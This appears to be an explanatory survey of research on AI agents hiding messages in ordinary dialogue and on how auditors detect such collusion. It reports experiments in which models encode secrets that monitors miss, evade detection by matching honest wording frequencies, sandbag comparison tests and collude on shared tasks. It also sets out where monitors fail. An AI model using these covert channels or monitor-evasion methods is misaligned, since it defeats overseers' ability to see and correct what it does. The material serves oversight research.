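A correct answer doesn't prove that the receiver read the message accurately. Someone who sees "mee_ing at noon" will say "meeting" without needing the missing letter. Language models fill gaps in a similar way. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely sequence of words. The decoding rule is the same in both cases, so the likelihood of the answer should make no difference. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, did better on both kinds of text, but its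 accuracy still ranged from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely, according to *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024).

Tailor and colleagues tested this by editing texts whose hidden phrases Gemini-3.5-Flash had already recovered. Some edits changed the wording but kept the hidden phrase. Others replaced the whole phrase or changed one character of it. The verifier confirmed that each edited text carried the intended phrase, and Gemini's instructions stayed the same.

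| Edit | Texts | Returned the old phrase | Returned the new phrase | Returned something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden phrase kept | 60 | 59 | – | 1 |
| Whole phrase replaced | 49 | 0 | 48 | 1 |
| One character changed | 58 | 44 | 4 | 10 |

Gemini followed 48 of the 49 full replacements, so it clearly wasn't inventing phrases to suit the visible question. But after a one-character change, it still returned the original phrase 44 times out of 58. An end-to-end test that compared its answers with the original phrase would have counted these 44 as successes, even though the text no longer contained that phrase.

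The most likely explanation is that Gemini reads most of the message and then corrects it into something sensible. When the researchers changed "media molds us" to "meeia molds us", Gemini returned "media molds us". When they changed "ocean trash" to "pcean trash", it returned "pecan trash". But when they changed "virtual care here" to "virtual case here", which is also made of real words, it returned the new phrase.

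Such corrections are often justified. Suppose a receiver would misread "media" as "meeia" once in 2,500 attempts, but senders write "media" 10,000 times as often as "meeia". If the receiver reads "meeia", the odds are 4 to 1 that the sender wrote "media". Neither "care" nor "case" is that much more common than the other, so the receiver should rely on the letters in the text to choose between them.

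This explanation doesn't fit every case, since Gemini returned "tolar is clean" without correcting it to "solar". The experiment doesn't show whether Gemini misread the letters or read them correctly and then tidied up its answer. It also doesn't separate the size of an edit from the plausibility of the result, because many one-character edits produce misspellings.

Guessing helps a receiver recover English phrases much more than it helps with the secrets that matter in many negotiations. If the receiver misreads one digit of a $10,400 price limit, the result could be $10,900, which looks just as plausible. Tests that hide ordinary phrases may therefore overstate how reliably agents can pass on prices, account numbers or passwords.

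### What this means for an overseer

A company that tests its agent by having it write hidden messages to itself may get a falsely reassuring score. If the agent writes these messages well but reads them badly, it will miss most of them in the test, but another company's agent may be able to read them. An overseer should therefore check the sender's text directly where possible and try several receivers, including some stronger than the agents it plans to deploy. Differences between the receivers' results may also help reveal that a text contains something hidden.

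Tests of safeguards have the same weakness. Tailor and colleagues note that if receivers recover fewer messages after an intervention, the intervention may have removed the messages or only made them harder to read. If the messages are only harder to read, an upgraded receiver could still recover them.

If the supplier keeps its transcripts and replaces its agent next year, the new agent may be able to read messages the old one missed, just as Gemini recovered 157 phrases from texts in which Claude-Haiku-4.5 found only one. Receivers can also improve through experience, without an upgrade, as Dineen and colleagues' receivers did.

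Historical ciphers give some idea of how quickly old texts can become readable. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that an engineer used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode, in six hours, an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals that had gone unsolved for more than 200 years. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, says people using AI have cracked most of them since mid-September.

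The comparison has limits. People can see that a cipher needs solving, but they won't look for a hidden message unless they suspect there is one. Tomokiyo expects some ciphers to remain unsolved for years because there is too little relevant data, and a hidden message of a few bits provides even less. If the agents used a one-time pad properly and then destroyed the key, no future model could recover the message from the transcript alone.

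How much an old message matters also depends on how long its secret stays useful. A buyer's price limit for one delivery may be worthless in a year, but an unchanged password or a customer's medical history may still be valuable. Auditors can also recheck old transcripts whenever a stronger model becomes available, but by then the supplier may have read its own copy, which the buyer can't delete.

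## What an auditor can learn from the text alone

An auditor that rechecks old transcripts with a stronger model still has only the words. Closer reading may not help if an honest agent could have written the same words for ordinary reasons. The argument that reading transcripts cannot rule out a hidden conversation has four premises:

1. Honest dialogue leaves room for choice in the wording.
2. The two agents share something the auditor lacks, such as a key, a convention or a common history.
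3. The agents are able to use it.
4. The auditor only reads.

If all four conditions hold for the buyer's agent and the supplier's agent, the buyer's agent can hide messages in its choice among wordings that an honest agent would also use, while using each one as often as an honest agent would. No test of the text can then distinguish it from an honest agent, so an agent that passes may still be hiding messages.

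### Is there enough choice?

Chat models are predictable, which is the best reason to doubt that honest dialogue leaves much room for hidden messages. On science and mathematics exam questions, *LLM Probability Concentration* measured an effective 1.28 choices per token for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and 1.23 for a related model trained to reason at length. The number usually falls as a reply gets longer, because the model is continuing its own earlier words. Using the remaining choices to hide a message may also make the answers worse. When the researchers cut off a small reasoning model partway through its answers and had it continue afresh, its accuracy dropped sharply.

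But even at 1.23 choices per token, four tokens have room for a yes-or-no answer. The same study found that unexpected feedback, such as news that part of a plan had failed, raised the number of choices again, though by less in heavily tuned models. Two agents give each other news at every turn, so their conversation also creates new choices. And rewording a delivery confirmation is much less likely to spoil the work than restarting a chain of reasoning.

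An operator could try to remove its agent's choice of tokens by making it always take the most probable one, then rerun the agent to check that it produces the same text. This would be a strong check on an agent that the operator fully controls. But it requires identical output on every run, which ordinary servers often don't produce, and the buyer cannot rerun the supplier's agent.

### What the auditor lacks

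A security task from Dineen and colleagues shows how much a shared history can matter. A security provider's agent knew which of four connections was malicious and had instructions to keep this confidential. It summarized a public report for a customer's agent, which then chose a connection to block. A monitor saw the report and the proposed summary, and could stop any summary that appeared to disclose or encode the malicious connection.

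When GPT-5.6 Sol played both roles, the monitor approved every final summary, and the receiver blocked the right connection 98.8% of the time. With the same summaries but no memory of earlier rounds, the receiver was right only 26% of the time, about the same as guessing. In one game, every summary for one connection contained "the investigation team remains assigned", while every summary for another contained "the assigned team continues investigating". The receiver got all 16 final cases right with its history and six without it.

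But an auditor could log that history, which consisted of the messages, the receiver's choices and whether each choice was right. If the auditor gave the log to its own copy of Sol, that copy might well read the next summary as accurately as the receiver did. The log could be short, since the receiver needed only the latest eight rounds to reach 95.6% accuracy. The monitor was at a disadvantage because it judged each message on its own.

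A learned convention therefore hides two agents' conversation only from an auditor whose records are less complete than theirs. Many auditors have this disadvantage when the agents belong to different organisations. Ghanem (2026) points out in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* that such an auditor often sees only some of the messages, tool calls and timing. In a price negotiation, for example, the supplier's agent might never state its guess about the buyer's limit, and the auditor might never find out whether the guess was right.

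A key is harder to overcome than a convention, because even a complete log of the messages doesn't contain the key. Vaikuntanathan and Zamir's result means the log can lack the key even when the agents agree on it during the logged conversation.

### Whether agents can do it

Until recently, the best reason to doubt that agents could hold hidden conversations was that models were bad at hiding messages. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski et al.) reports that under standard conditions, the models tested could not encode even short messages without a monitor noticing. They could succeed with extra help, such as unmonitored working space and a chance to agree on an encoding scheme.

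Newer models differ widely. In the security task, Sol was always both the receiver and the monitor, while five models each served as the sender. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and a blocked message counted as a failure.

| Sender | Final summaries delivered | Connection identified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.4% | 21.9% |
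| Claude Opus 5 | 80.0% | 36.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 3.8% |

Two of the five senders communicated reliably, and Opus did so in three games out of ten. In one of those three, Opus signalled through the initials of adjectives, and the receiver could identify 13 of 16 findings even without its history. The monitor ran the same model as the receiver and was instructed to block coded messages. It missed the signal but might have been able to read it if it had looked for one.

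Schroeder de Witt argues that improvements in models help agents hide conversations more than they help auditors find them. A more capable overseer gets better at interpreting messages and probing systems, but agents can use obfuscation to defeat interpretation and authentication to defeat probing. More capable agents also get directly better at building hidden channels and agreeing on how to use them.

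An auditor that only reads the text cannot detect a hidden conversation if the sender matches the frequencies of honest text exactly. A language model that improvises a code is unlikely to match them so exactly, and a better auditor can detect more of the discrepancies.

### An auditor can do more than read

Most organisations can do more than read the messages. They can also reword or restrict them, watch what the receiver does, and examine the internal states of the models they run. Ghanem proposes a detector that combines the wording of messages with their timing and the agents' tool calls, so that agents would have to hide their traces in all three at once. The paper gives only placeholder results, so we don't yet know how well the detector works.

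This objection is correct. The argument covers only one method of oversight, reading the text, and it gives organisations a reason to use others as well. It still matters because reading takes little effort and is sometimes the only method left, as when a company investigates last month's negotiations and can't go back and reword the messages.

### What the argument does not claim

Evidence that agents hold hidden conversations has to come from experiments or incidents. An auditor can't rule out a hidden conversation from a transcript alone, but that doesn't show that agents have them. A transcript of two human negotiators can't rule out a private code either, and we don't conclude that most negotiators have one.

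An auditor can still catch crude signals. The monitor or the format checks stopped 90% of Sonnet's final summaries. An auditor can also catch a sender that uses some wordings too often. The careless sender gave itself away this way in about 20 messages. When someone checks the text, agents have to communicate more carefully, and usually more slowly.

### One set of messages, many possible leaks

*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) works out how much a passive auditor can miss. Its example is a personal assistant that can read its user's health records and hands routine jobs to another company's agent. The auditor reads everything the assistant sends. The researchers generously assume that the auditor also knows how common each private fact is, how an honest assistant would write, how the receiver responds to each message, and the exact frequency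 of every message sent. The auditor doesn't know which private fact lay behind which message.

They prove that the messages are then compatible with any amount of leakage from zero up to a maximum that depends only on the frequencies of the private facts and of the messages. A small case shows why. Suppose the buyer's limit is equally likely to be above or below $10,000, and honest agents write "Tuesday works" two times in three and "Tuesday is fine" one time in three. Here are three agents that an auditor cannot tell apart:

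| Agent | Writes "works" when the limit is below $10,000 | Writes "works" when the limit is above $10,000 | Writes "works" overall | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 bits |
| Partly leaking | 5/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.093 bits |
| Leaking as much as possible | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.459 bits |

The last agent writes "Tuesday is fine" only when the limit is above $10,000, so a supplier's agent that knows the rule can be certain of that when it reads those words. When it reads "Tuesday works", there is a 3/4 chance that the limit is below $10,000. If the supplier's agent always picks the more likely answer, it will be right five times in six, compared with one time in two if the last agent is honest.

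The maximum comes from the same identity as in minimum-entropy coupling. The private bit has an entropy of 1 bit and the message 0.918 bits. The most revealing way to pair them has a joint entropy of 1.459 bits. The leak is therefore

1 + 0.918 − 1.459 = 0.459 bits.

For realistic messages, finding the exact maximum is as hard as finding the coupling itself. A program can quickly estimate the maximum to within one bit, but that estimate is of little use when the secret is only one bit long.

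The maximum leak can grow faster than the number of messages. With two independent private bits and two independent messages, an agent that learns each bit just before it writes can leak up to 1.099 bits, more than twice the 0.459 possible with one message. An agent that knows both bits at the start can leak up to 1.394. A longer exchange gives the agent more combinations of wordings to match to combinations of secrets. It also helps the auditor somewhat, because the agent must reproduce the honest frequencies of whole transcripts as well as single messages.

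From the text alone, an auditor can determine exactly how much leaked only if the private fact is already certain, so there is nothing to leak, or if the message never varies and so can't carry the fact.

#### Knowing the task does not help, but knowing the secret does

An auditor that understands the task does not always do better, as an example from Pandey and colleagues shows. An agent reads incident reports and sends each one to one of 16 teams. Each message names the right team and includes a detail that can take two equally common forms. An honest agent chooses the form at random, while a leaking agent uses it to reveal a private bit about the incident. A leaking message therefore carries 5 bits about the report, one more than an honest one. Both agents send every report to the right team, so an auditor that knows the correct team for every report, sees every message and watches what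 the receiver does still sees no difference between them.

An auditor who can also see the private bit next to each message, however, can check whether the agent's choice matches it. The leaking agent's choice always matches, while an honest agent's matches half the time. The auditor can tell the two agents apart with 75% accuracy from one message, and an honest agent has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten times in a row.

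A company that audits its own agent can often get this information, because it can log what the agent knew when it wrote each message. It may also be able to rerun the agent with a different secret and see whether the wording changes. It can't do either with another company's agent. An outside auditor would need a copy of the private records, which isn't an option if the aim is to keep them private. Even complete records aren't enough to catch two agents that share a fresh key bit for each message, as in the coin-toss example.

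### How monitors performed

Pandey and colleagues also tested monitors on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using 64 invented incident reports. The sender wrote several honest drafts of each message and used a private bit to choose which one to send. The receiver recovered the bit in all 8,192 test rounds. Hiding the bit barely affected the visible task, with 98.6% of reports going to the right team, compared with 98.9% for an honest sender.

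The researchers scored each monitor by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random guilty case as more suspicious than a random innocent one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. They also tried a second sender, designed to leave the message frequencies almost unchanged.

| What the monitor uses | Messages judged together | AUROC, sender that chooses among drafts | AUROC, sender that preserves frequencies |
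|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 1 | 0.504 | 0.503 |
| Patterns of characters | 1 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| How improbable the text is | 1 | 0.496 | 0.495 |
| The sender's selection rule | 1 | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| The sender's selection rule | 16 | 0.972 | 0.540 |
| The code and the true private bits | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The three general monitors performed close to chance. The honest model had written every message they saw, so nothing about the style was unusual.

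The monitor that knew the selection rule did better because the honest drafts revealed some private information. The model had instructions to leave out administrative details such as which shift had received the report, but 18.8% of its honest messages contained at least one. Suppose a draft that mentions the night shift appears mostly when the private bit is 1. If the sender's rule favours that draft when the bit is 1, the phrase will appear more often than in honest messages, and the monitor can look for the excess. If a draft is equally likely for either value of the bit, the sender favours it for one value and avoids it for the other, so its overall frequency stays the same.

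Pandey and colleagues prove that, when the private bit and the code are both evenly balanced, the change in message frequencies is proportional to how much honest messages already depend on the secret. They predicted from the honest messages alone that no monitor could score above 0.671 on a single message, and the best one scored 0.645. An operator who teaches its agent to be more discreet therefore also makes this kind of selection harder to detect.

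These scores overstate how well an auditor would do in practice, because the informed monitor knew the selection rule, the model, its instructions and all 64 possible reports. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the best detector for a known encoding does not carry over to an arbitrary one unless the auditor knows what family of encodings to expect. A real auditor would usually have to start with something closer to the general monitors. However, the experiment used one small model and one artificial task, and a sender doing more varied work might leave traces that this one didn't.

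### Why pooling messages helps

The informed monitor's score for a single message contains a little evidence and a lot of chance variation. When the monitor adds up its scores over *n* independent messages, the evidence grows in proportion to *n* but the chance variation only in proportion to √*n*. The ratio of evidence to chance variation is therefore four times as high for sixteen messages as for one. If the scores were normally distributed, this would raise an AUROC of 0.645 to about 0.93. The measured value was higher, at 0.972, but it came from only 64 groups of guilty messages and 64 groups of honest ones.

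How many messages an auditor needs depends on how far the sender shifts the frequencies. If honest agents use the wordings with probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ and the sender uses them with probabilities *q*₁, …, *q*ₙ, let

*c* = (*q*₁ − *p*₁)²/*p*₁ + … + (*q*ₙ − *p*ₙ)²/*p*ₙ.

In the balanced case, the auditor needs roughly 1/*c* messages to have a reasonable chance of detecting the sender. If the sender turns a 50/50 choice into 60/40, *c* is 0.04 and 1/*c* is 25. Counting the wordings gives an AUROC of about 0.76 with 25 messages and about 0.92 with 100. If the sender shifts the choice only to 51/49, a tenth as far, *c* falls to 0.0004 and the auditor needs about 2,500 messages, 100 times as many, to reach an AUROC of about 0.76.

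Pooling stops helping when the sender leaves the frequencies unchanged, because *c* is then zero and there is no evidence to add up. In the experiment, the informed monitor scored 0.540 against the second sender over 16 messages, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.450 to 0.633, which includes the score expected from guessing.

Pooling messages can also fail when most of them have no hidden content. If only one message in a group of 16 has any, the other 15 add only noise, and the AUROC falls to about 0.54 under the same bell-curve assumption. An auditor that knew which message to examine would get 0.645 from that message alone. A long transcript therefore protects a sender that signals rarely more than one that signals constantly.

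The groups in the experiment came from separate interactions, whereas the messages in a real dialogue depend on one another. This dependence can help an auditor that knows the code, because it will soon notice if an agent keeps signalling the same fact. But ten similar messages written in one mood or under one set of instructions give less evidence than ten unrelated ones, and an auditor that treats them as independent will be overconfident.

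### A million dialogues

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if hidden conversations are rare. Suppose a company screens a million dialogues, of which 100 contain hidden messages. Its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which gives 90 correct flags and 9,999 false alarms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden messages | 90 | 10 | 100 |
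| No hidden messages | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,089 alerts, 90 are real, or about one in 112. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take nearly 1,700 hours.

Reviewing flagged dialogues would also be unusually difficult. A reviewer can generally tell whether a suspected spam email is spam by reading it. But a dialogue about a delivery reads the same whether or not it contains a hidden conversation, so the reviewer would need evidence from outside the text.

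Half of the alerts would be real only if the detector wrongly flagged about one honest dialogue in 11,000. Confirming this rate would take tens of thousands of dialogues known to contain nothing hidden, and Anwar and colleagues doubt that auditors can assemble such a set. At the threshold Pandey and colleagues chose for groups of 16, their informed monitor caught 36 of the 64 guilty groups and wrongly flagged one of the 64 honest ones. One false alarm in 64 is consistent with an underlying false-alarm rate of about 0.04% to 8%.

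A second test could reduce the false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, both tests would flag 81 hidden conversations and about 100 honest ones, so about 45% of the remaining alerts would be real. But two detectors applied to the same text are likely to make errors on the same odd phrasing. A second test is more likely to be independent if it uses a different kind of evidence.

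A detector's alerts are much more likely to be correct when the auditor already has a reason for suspicion. Suppose a buyer notices that one supplier's offers are repeatedly just under its secret limit, and estimates that one in ten of its dialogues with that supplier contains a hidden message. In 1,000 such dialogues, the same detector would flag 90 of the 100 that contain hidden messages and nine of the 900 that don't, so about 91% of its alerts would be correct.

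## Looking for hidden messages in what the receiver does

In the last example, the buyer became suspicious because of the supplier's prices, not anything in the transcript. Anwar and colleagues turn their definition of a hidden message into a test that also looks at a message's effects. The auditor gives the same message and task to the receiver and to an equally able agent that doesn't know the code, then compares how much the message helps each one. The test doesn't rely on odd wording, so it can work even when the sender matches honest text exactly.

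### Usable information

Mutual information measures what a message would reveal to a reader with unlimited skill and computing power. A letter in French contains the same information whoever holds it, but it is useless to someone who reads only English. Anwar and colleagues therefore measure usable information, an idea they adapt from work by Xu and colleagues in 2020. It is the amount by which a message raises the best average score that a given kind of agent can achieve on a task:

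*I* = *U*(with the message) − *U*(without the message).

The auditor chooses the task and how to score it, for instance by the percentage of correct answers. Usable information can't be negative, because an agent can always ignore the message. Unlike mutual information, it can increase when the message is processed. For example, a translator adds no facts to the French letter but makes it far more usable.

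### The steganographic gap

The steganographic gap is the difference between what the receiver gains from a message and what the comparison agent gains:

Δ = *I*(receiver) − *I*(comparison agent).

The normalised gap divides this by the receiver's gain:

Δ / *I*(receiver) = 1 − *I*(comparison agent) / *I*(receiver).

Suppose the task is to guess whether the buyer's limit is above $10,000, and the receiver and the comparison agent are each right 60% of the time without the message. With the message, the receiver is right 90% of the time and the comparison agent 65%. Their gains are 30 and 5 percentage points, so the gap is 25 points. The normalised gap is 25/30, or 0.83, which means the comparison agent misses about five sixths of the receiver's benefit.

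These are averages over many messages. If the agents read 50 messages, the difference between 90% and 65% has a standard error of about 8 points, so a single negotiation provides almost no evidence.

The size of the gap depends on how useful the hidden content is, not on its amount. One bit about the buyer's limit could produce a large gap, while a long hidden message irrelevant to the task produces none. Prioritizing hidden content by its usefulness is sensible for a buyer worried about losing money.

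### Experiments on written reasoning

Most of the experiments study reasoning that the same model writes and later uses. Anwar and colleagues simulated the hiding because they considered current models' abilities too limited.

In the simplest experiment, the receiver saw plain notes and the comparison agent saw a copy with some words in Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. With half the words encoded, the notes raised the receiver's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 32% to 91% and the comparison agent's from 32% to 67%. The normalised gap was 0.41, compared with about 0 when nothing was encoded and 1 when everything was. The researchers created this difference themselves, so the result confirms that the measure works as expected but provides little evidence about hidden messages in practice.

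The same experiment shows why each agent's score without the notes matters. When a smaller model served as the comparison agent and nothing was encoded, the notes raised its score from 15% to 93%. It gained more than the receiver, so the gap was −19 points.

A more realistic experiment trained small models to track a series of coin flips without writing "heads" or "tails". One model learned to write "Sun" and "Moon" instead, and another learned to use "East" and "West" as well. The second model's notes raised its own accuracy by 52 points, that of the "Sun" and "Moon" model by 37, and that of a model trained without codewords by only about 4. With longer to reason, comparison agents could also work out the simpler code, which narrowed the gap.

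In a third experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning about programming tasks in a substitution cipher. The reasoning mentioned a secret input, and the auditing task was to name it.

| Training examples | Receiver's gain | GPT-4.1's gain | GPT-5's gain | Normalised gap with GPT-4.1 | Normalised gap with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 86.7 points | 77.7 points | 30.3 points | 0.10 | 0.65 |
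| 6,000 | 23.5 points | 18.8 points | 0 points | 0.20 | 1.00 |

With 6,000 examples, the normalised gap with GPT-5 reached its maximum, but the receiver became much worse at recovering the secret, and the plain gap fell from 56 points to 24. An auditor who saw only the normalised figures would conclude that the problem had got worse, so it makes sense to report both gaps.

GPT-5's scores are also hard to interpret. It often returned an empty answer when given the cipher, perhaps because its safety training discouraged it from handling such text. So part of the gap comes from GPT-5 not attempting the task.

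### Loan summaries

The experiment most like a message between agents used loan applications. A model summarized each application, and in a separate run the same model read only the summary and decided whether to accept the applicant. The correct decision always depended on whether the applicant was English or Welsh, which the summary could not mention. Someone who knew only the applicant's finances could be right about 70% of the time.

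Anwar and colleagues trained the model to signal nationality in six ways. They trained the comparison agent to make the same decisions from 1,500 ordinary summaries.

| Signal | Receiver | Comparison agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or small letters | 100% | 48% | 52 points |
| Numbered or bulleted lists | 100% | 66% | 34 points |
| "Employment" or "job" | 100% | 73% | 28 points |
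| Active or passive voice | 100% | 74% | 27 points |
| Invented risk categories or none | 100% | 52% | 48 points |
| Favourable or unfavourable view of the same facts | 100% | 72% | 28 points |

(The researchers calculated the gaps before rounding.)

The test found all six signals, including the last, which changes what the summary claims about the applicant and not just its wording. But the 52-point gap is too high. The summaries with signals in their headings were longer and more tentative than the ones the comparison agent had trained on, and the agent accepted applicants regardless of their finances. When the researchers had it rewrite each summary in its own style first, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which would reduce the gap to about 35 points. Rewriting didn't help with the invented risk categories, which misled the comparison agent but which the receiver had learned to ignore.

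In another loan experiment, the model described Welsh applicants in a positive tone and English applicants in a negative one. Any capable reader could use the tone, so the receiver and the comparison agent both predicted the decision correctly about 88% of the time, and there was no positive gap. A buyer's agent that reveals a high limit by sounding eager would also leak information without producing a gap, so the buyer would need another test to find the leak.

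### What carries over to a dialogue

The formulas work unchanged for two agents, but the test requires an auditor who can intercept a message, replay it to both agents and see their responses without real consequences. A company that runs both agents can do this. The buyer can replay messages to its own agent but can't rerun the supplier's agent, which would be the one to exploit a leak about the buyer's limit.

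The buyer could instead give its agent a randomly chosen limit in each negotiation and check whether the supplier's offers rise and fall with it. This can also happen without a hidden message, because an agent with a low limit turns down more offers. The buyer would therefore have to compare offers made before its agent had accepted or refused anything, across many negotiations.

The auditor must also replay messages to a receiver that still has the code. In Dineen and colleagues' security task, the receiver was right 98.8% of the time with its memory but only 26% without it. If we treat the receiver without its memory as the comparison agent, and assume that both would be right 25% of the time without the message, the gap is about 73 points and the normalised gap is 0.99. Dineen and colleagues weren't measuring this gap, but their result is better evidence than the experiments on reasoning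 that the idea works for dialogue, because the two agents had developed the code themselves.

### Finding an equally able agent

A comparison agent that is worse at the task will produce a gap even when nothing is hidden. In an example from Anwar and colleagues, a message is a noisy clue to a yes-or-no answer. A receiver that interprets the clue sensibly is right about 69% of the time, while a comparison agent that always gives the same answer is right 50% of the time, so the gap is about 19 points. They recommend trying several comparison agents of different ability. A gap that persists with very capable ones is better evidence of a code.

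A copy of the receiver's own model makes a fair comparison in ability, but it may also share the code. GPT-4.1 gained nearly as much as the fine-tuned receiver from the enciphered reasoning, and Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from one family may learn similar patterns. If two agents used a code that any copy of their model would expect, like GPT-5.6 Sol's code for weather sentences, the gap would be close to zero. A different model might miss the code, but then the auditor couldn't be sure whether the gap came from the code or from a difference in ability. Using both would help, because a small gap with the copy and a large one with other capable models would suggest a convention that the whole family shares.

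A receiver that suspects a test could also cheat by deliberately doing badly so that its gain matches the comparison agent's. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is harder than it sounds, because ignoring the message altogether would look suspicious, and the receiver would need to know how well the comparison agent does to match it. The auditor can keep that agent's identity secret or use several comparison agents.

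### Guessing the task and the moment

The auditor has to guess what the hidden message is for. In one experiment, the researchers added sentences such as "I am in evaluation mode" to some notes, then encoded all the words, but not the numbers, in Rot13. On a set of mostly scientific and mathematical questions, the gap was 37 points when the task was to detect the added sentences but 2.5 points when the task was to answer the question, so an auditor who tested only the answers would have found almost nothing.

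A company can test several tasks based on what it fears most, such as guessing its price limit, its deadline and its other suppliers. However, Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, a sender with a secret key can hide a message that produces a gap only on tasks outside the list. Longer lists still help, because a message must be useless for every task on the list to escape detection.

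The test also has to include whatever the receiver will know when it uses the message. Suppose the buyer's agent signals 1 if exactly one of two things is true: the limit is above $10,000, or the order number is odd. If odd and even order numbers are equally common, the signal alone gives no information about the limit, but a receiver that knows the order number can tell whether the limit is above $10,000. If the auditor leaves the order number out of the replay, the gap will be zero.

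Delay causes a similar problem. If the supplier's agent stores a hint about next month's budget and the test covers only today's deal, the auditor can't measure the hint's effect. The auditor could extend the test to later negotiations, but each extra month adds ordinary reasons for the supplier's behaviour to change.

### Innocent reasons for a gap

Two agents that have worked together for months can save time by writing "the same arrangement as in March". The receiver understands this but an outsider doesn't, so the message produces a large gap even though nobody is hiding anything. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that a positive gap cannot distinguish deliberate hiding from this kind of accidental advantage.

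The auditor can address this by giving the comparison agent the same records, and can run the test both with and without them. If the records close the gap, they may simply explain what happened in March. But if the agents learned a code from their shared history, the comparison agent may have learned it from the records too. Somebody still has to examine what in the records made the message useful. An agreement on pallets in March is innocent, but a record showing that "Tuesday works" always came before a high price is harder to explain.

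A gap is therefore best treated as a reason to investigate. It is a better reason than odd wording, because it shows that the message changes what the receiver can do.

### Watching many agents from outside

Ghanem considers a platform shared by agents with different owners, where the auditor has only a partial record of what the agents do and can't replay anything. On a procurement platform, for example, several suppliers' agents might secretly agree who will win each round, and every bid could still look reasonable on its own.

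Ghanem's proposed detector combines five kinds of evidence:

- how strongly an agent's output predicts the outcome, such as the winner, across repeated runs
- whether the pattern depends on which agent did what, which the detector tests by shuffling the agents' identities
- how far the wording departs from ordinary wording in the same setting
- the timing and frequency of messages and actions
- the order and content of tool calls

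Honest bidding can also produce some of these traces. A supplier that mentions a full warehouse may well bid low and win, so its words predict the outcome. Suppliers also have different costs, so swapping their identities would change the pattern even if nobody colluded.

The detector deals with this by comparing each case with episodes known to be honest. For a 1% false-alarm rate, it sets its threshold so that only about ten in 1,000 honest episodes score higher. Ghanem's stricter target of 0.1% would need at least about 1,000 honest episodes, and preferably many more. The rate holds only while honest agents behave as they did in those episodes, and a new model or a change in the market could quickly make it wrong.

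Both rates are design targets, since Ghanem has not yet reported measured results. The planned tests would simulate procurement, peer review and code review with 4 to 16 agents, and let the colluders keep changing their secret code to avoid detection. That would be a much harder test than detecting one fixed code.

The paper does prove a limit on any detector that only observes. If α is the false-alarm rate and ε is the relative entropy between honest and colluding behaviour, calculated with natural logarithms, then

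detection rate ≤ α + √(ε/2).

With α at 1% and ε at 0.005, the detector catches at most 6% of colluders. If the auditor sees only a quarter of the colluders' messages and each message contributes evidence independently, the limit falls to 3.5%. Here ε covers everything the auditor observes, including actions. Colluders who rig bids have to change some bids, so it is harder for them to keep ε small than if they changed only their wording.

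Ghanem expects two kinds of signal to be especially hard to catch. One is a choice between true statements, such as whether a review begins with a strength or a weakness. The other is a message spread over several sessions, because a detector that starts over each session never gathers enough evidence. Linking an agent's records across sessions would help if the agent keeps a stable identity.

### Measuring choices against a common goal

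In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) look for collusion in the results of agents' choices. The agents share a task, such as assigning software jobs to the people best suited to them, and a known rule scores the result. The auditor can therefore calculate the team's regret, which is how far its result falls short of the best possible one.

Each agent also has its own regret, which is the most it could have scored, given everyone else's choices, minus its actual score. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside a suspected group minus the average regret of those inside it. If two suspected agents each fall 1 point short of their best option and four others each fall 3 points short, the advantage is 2 points.

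Measuring both kinds of regret matters because colluders don't always damage the common goal. In a simulated hospital, colluding groups that included the agent in charge of supplies usually gained an advantage over the other agents, while the overall shortfall stayed about the same as with honest agents. An auditor who looked only at the team's result would have missed the collusion.

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models, giving two randomly chosen agents a private channel but no instruction to collude. A language model rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5, and its scores averaged 0.51 points higher with the private channel than without it. The coalition advantage rose by 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), so there was no reliable change in what the agents gained. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, which is close to what chance would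 produce, and in 15 when the researchers told the pair to maximise their joint reward.

The higher conversation scores are weak evidence of collusion. In one message from the private channel, an agent claims a task that suits it and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work, as a helpful colleague would. Some agents planned to collude but then failed to choose actions that would benefit them. GPT-4.1-mini gained a significant advantage in a larger test of 50 runs, but the researchers had picked it for this test because its earlier result was high.

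These agents had a separate channel, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could get the same results by hiding messages in open text. It also can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more opportunity to talk. But the coalition advantage can be measured regardless of how agents communicate. If hidden messages helped two agents take the best jobs, this measure could show it even if the auditor never found the messages.

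Ghanem describes the two approaches as complementary. Nakamura and colleagues' method works best when collusion visibly changes who benefits, and it is weaker when a slow hidden channel leaves the results mostly unchanged. It also requires the auditor to know which agents to suspect. Testing all 4,950 possible pairs among 100 agents with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 50 pairs if no agents were colluding.

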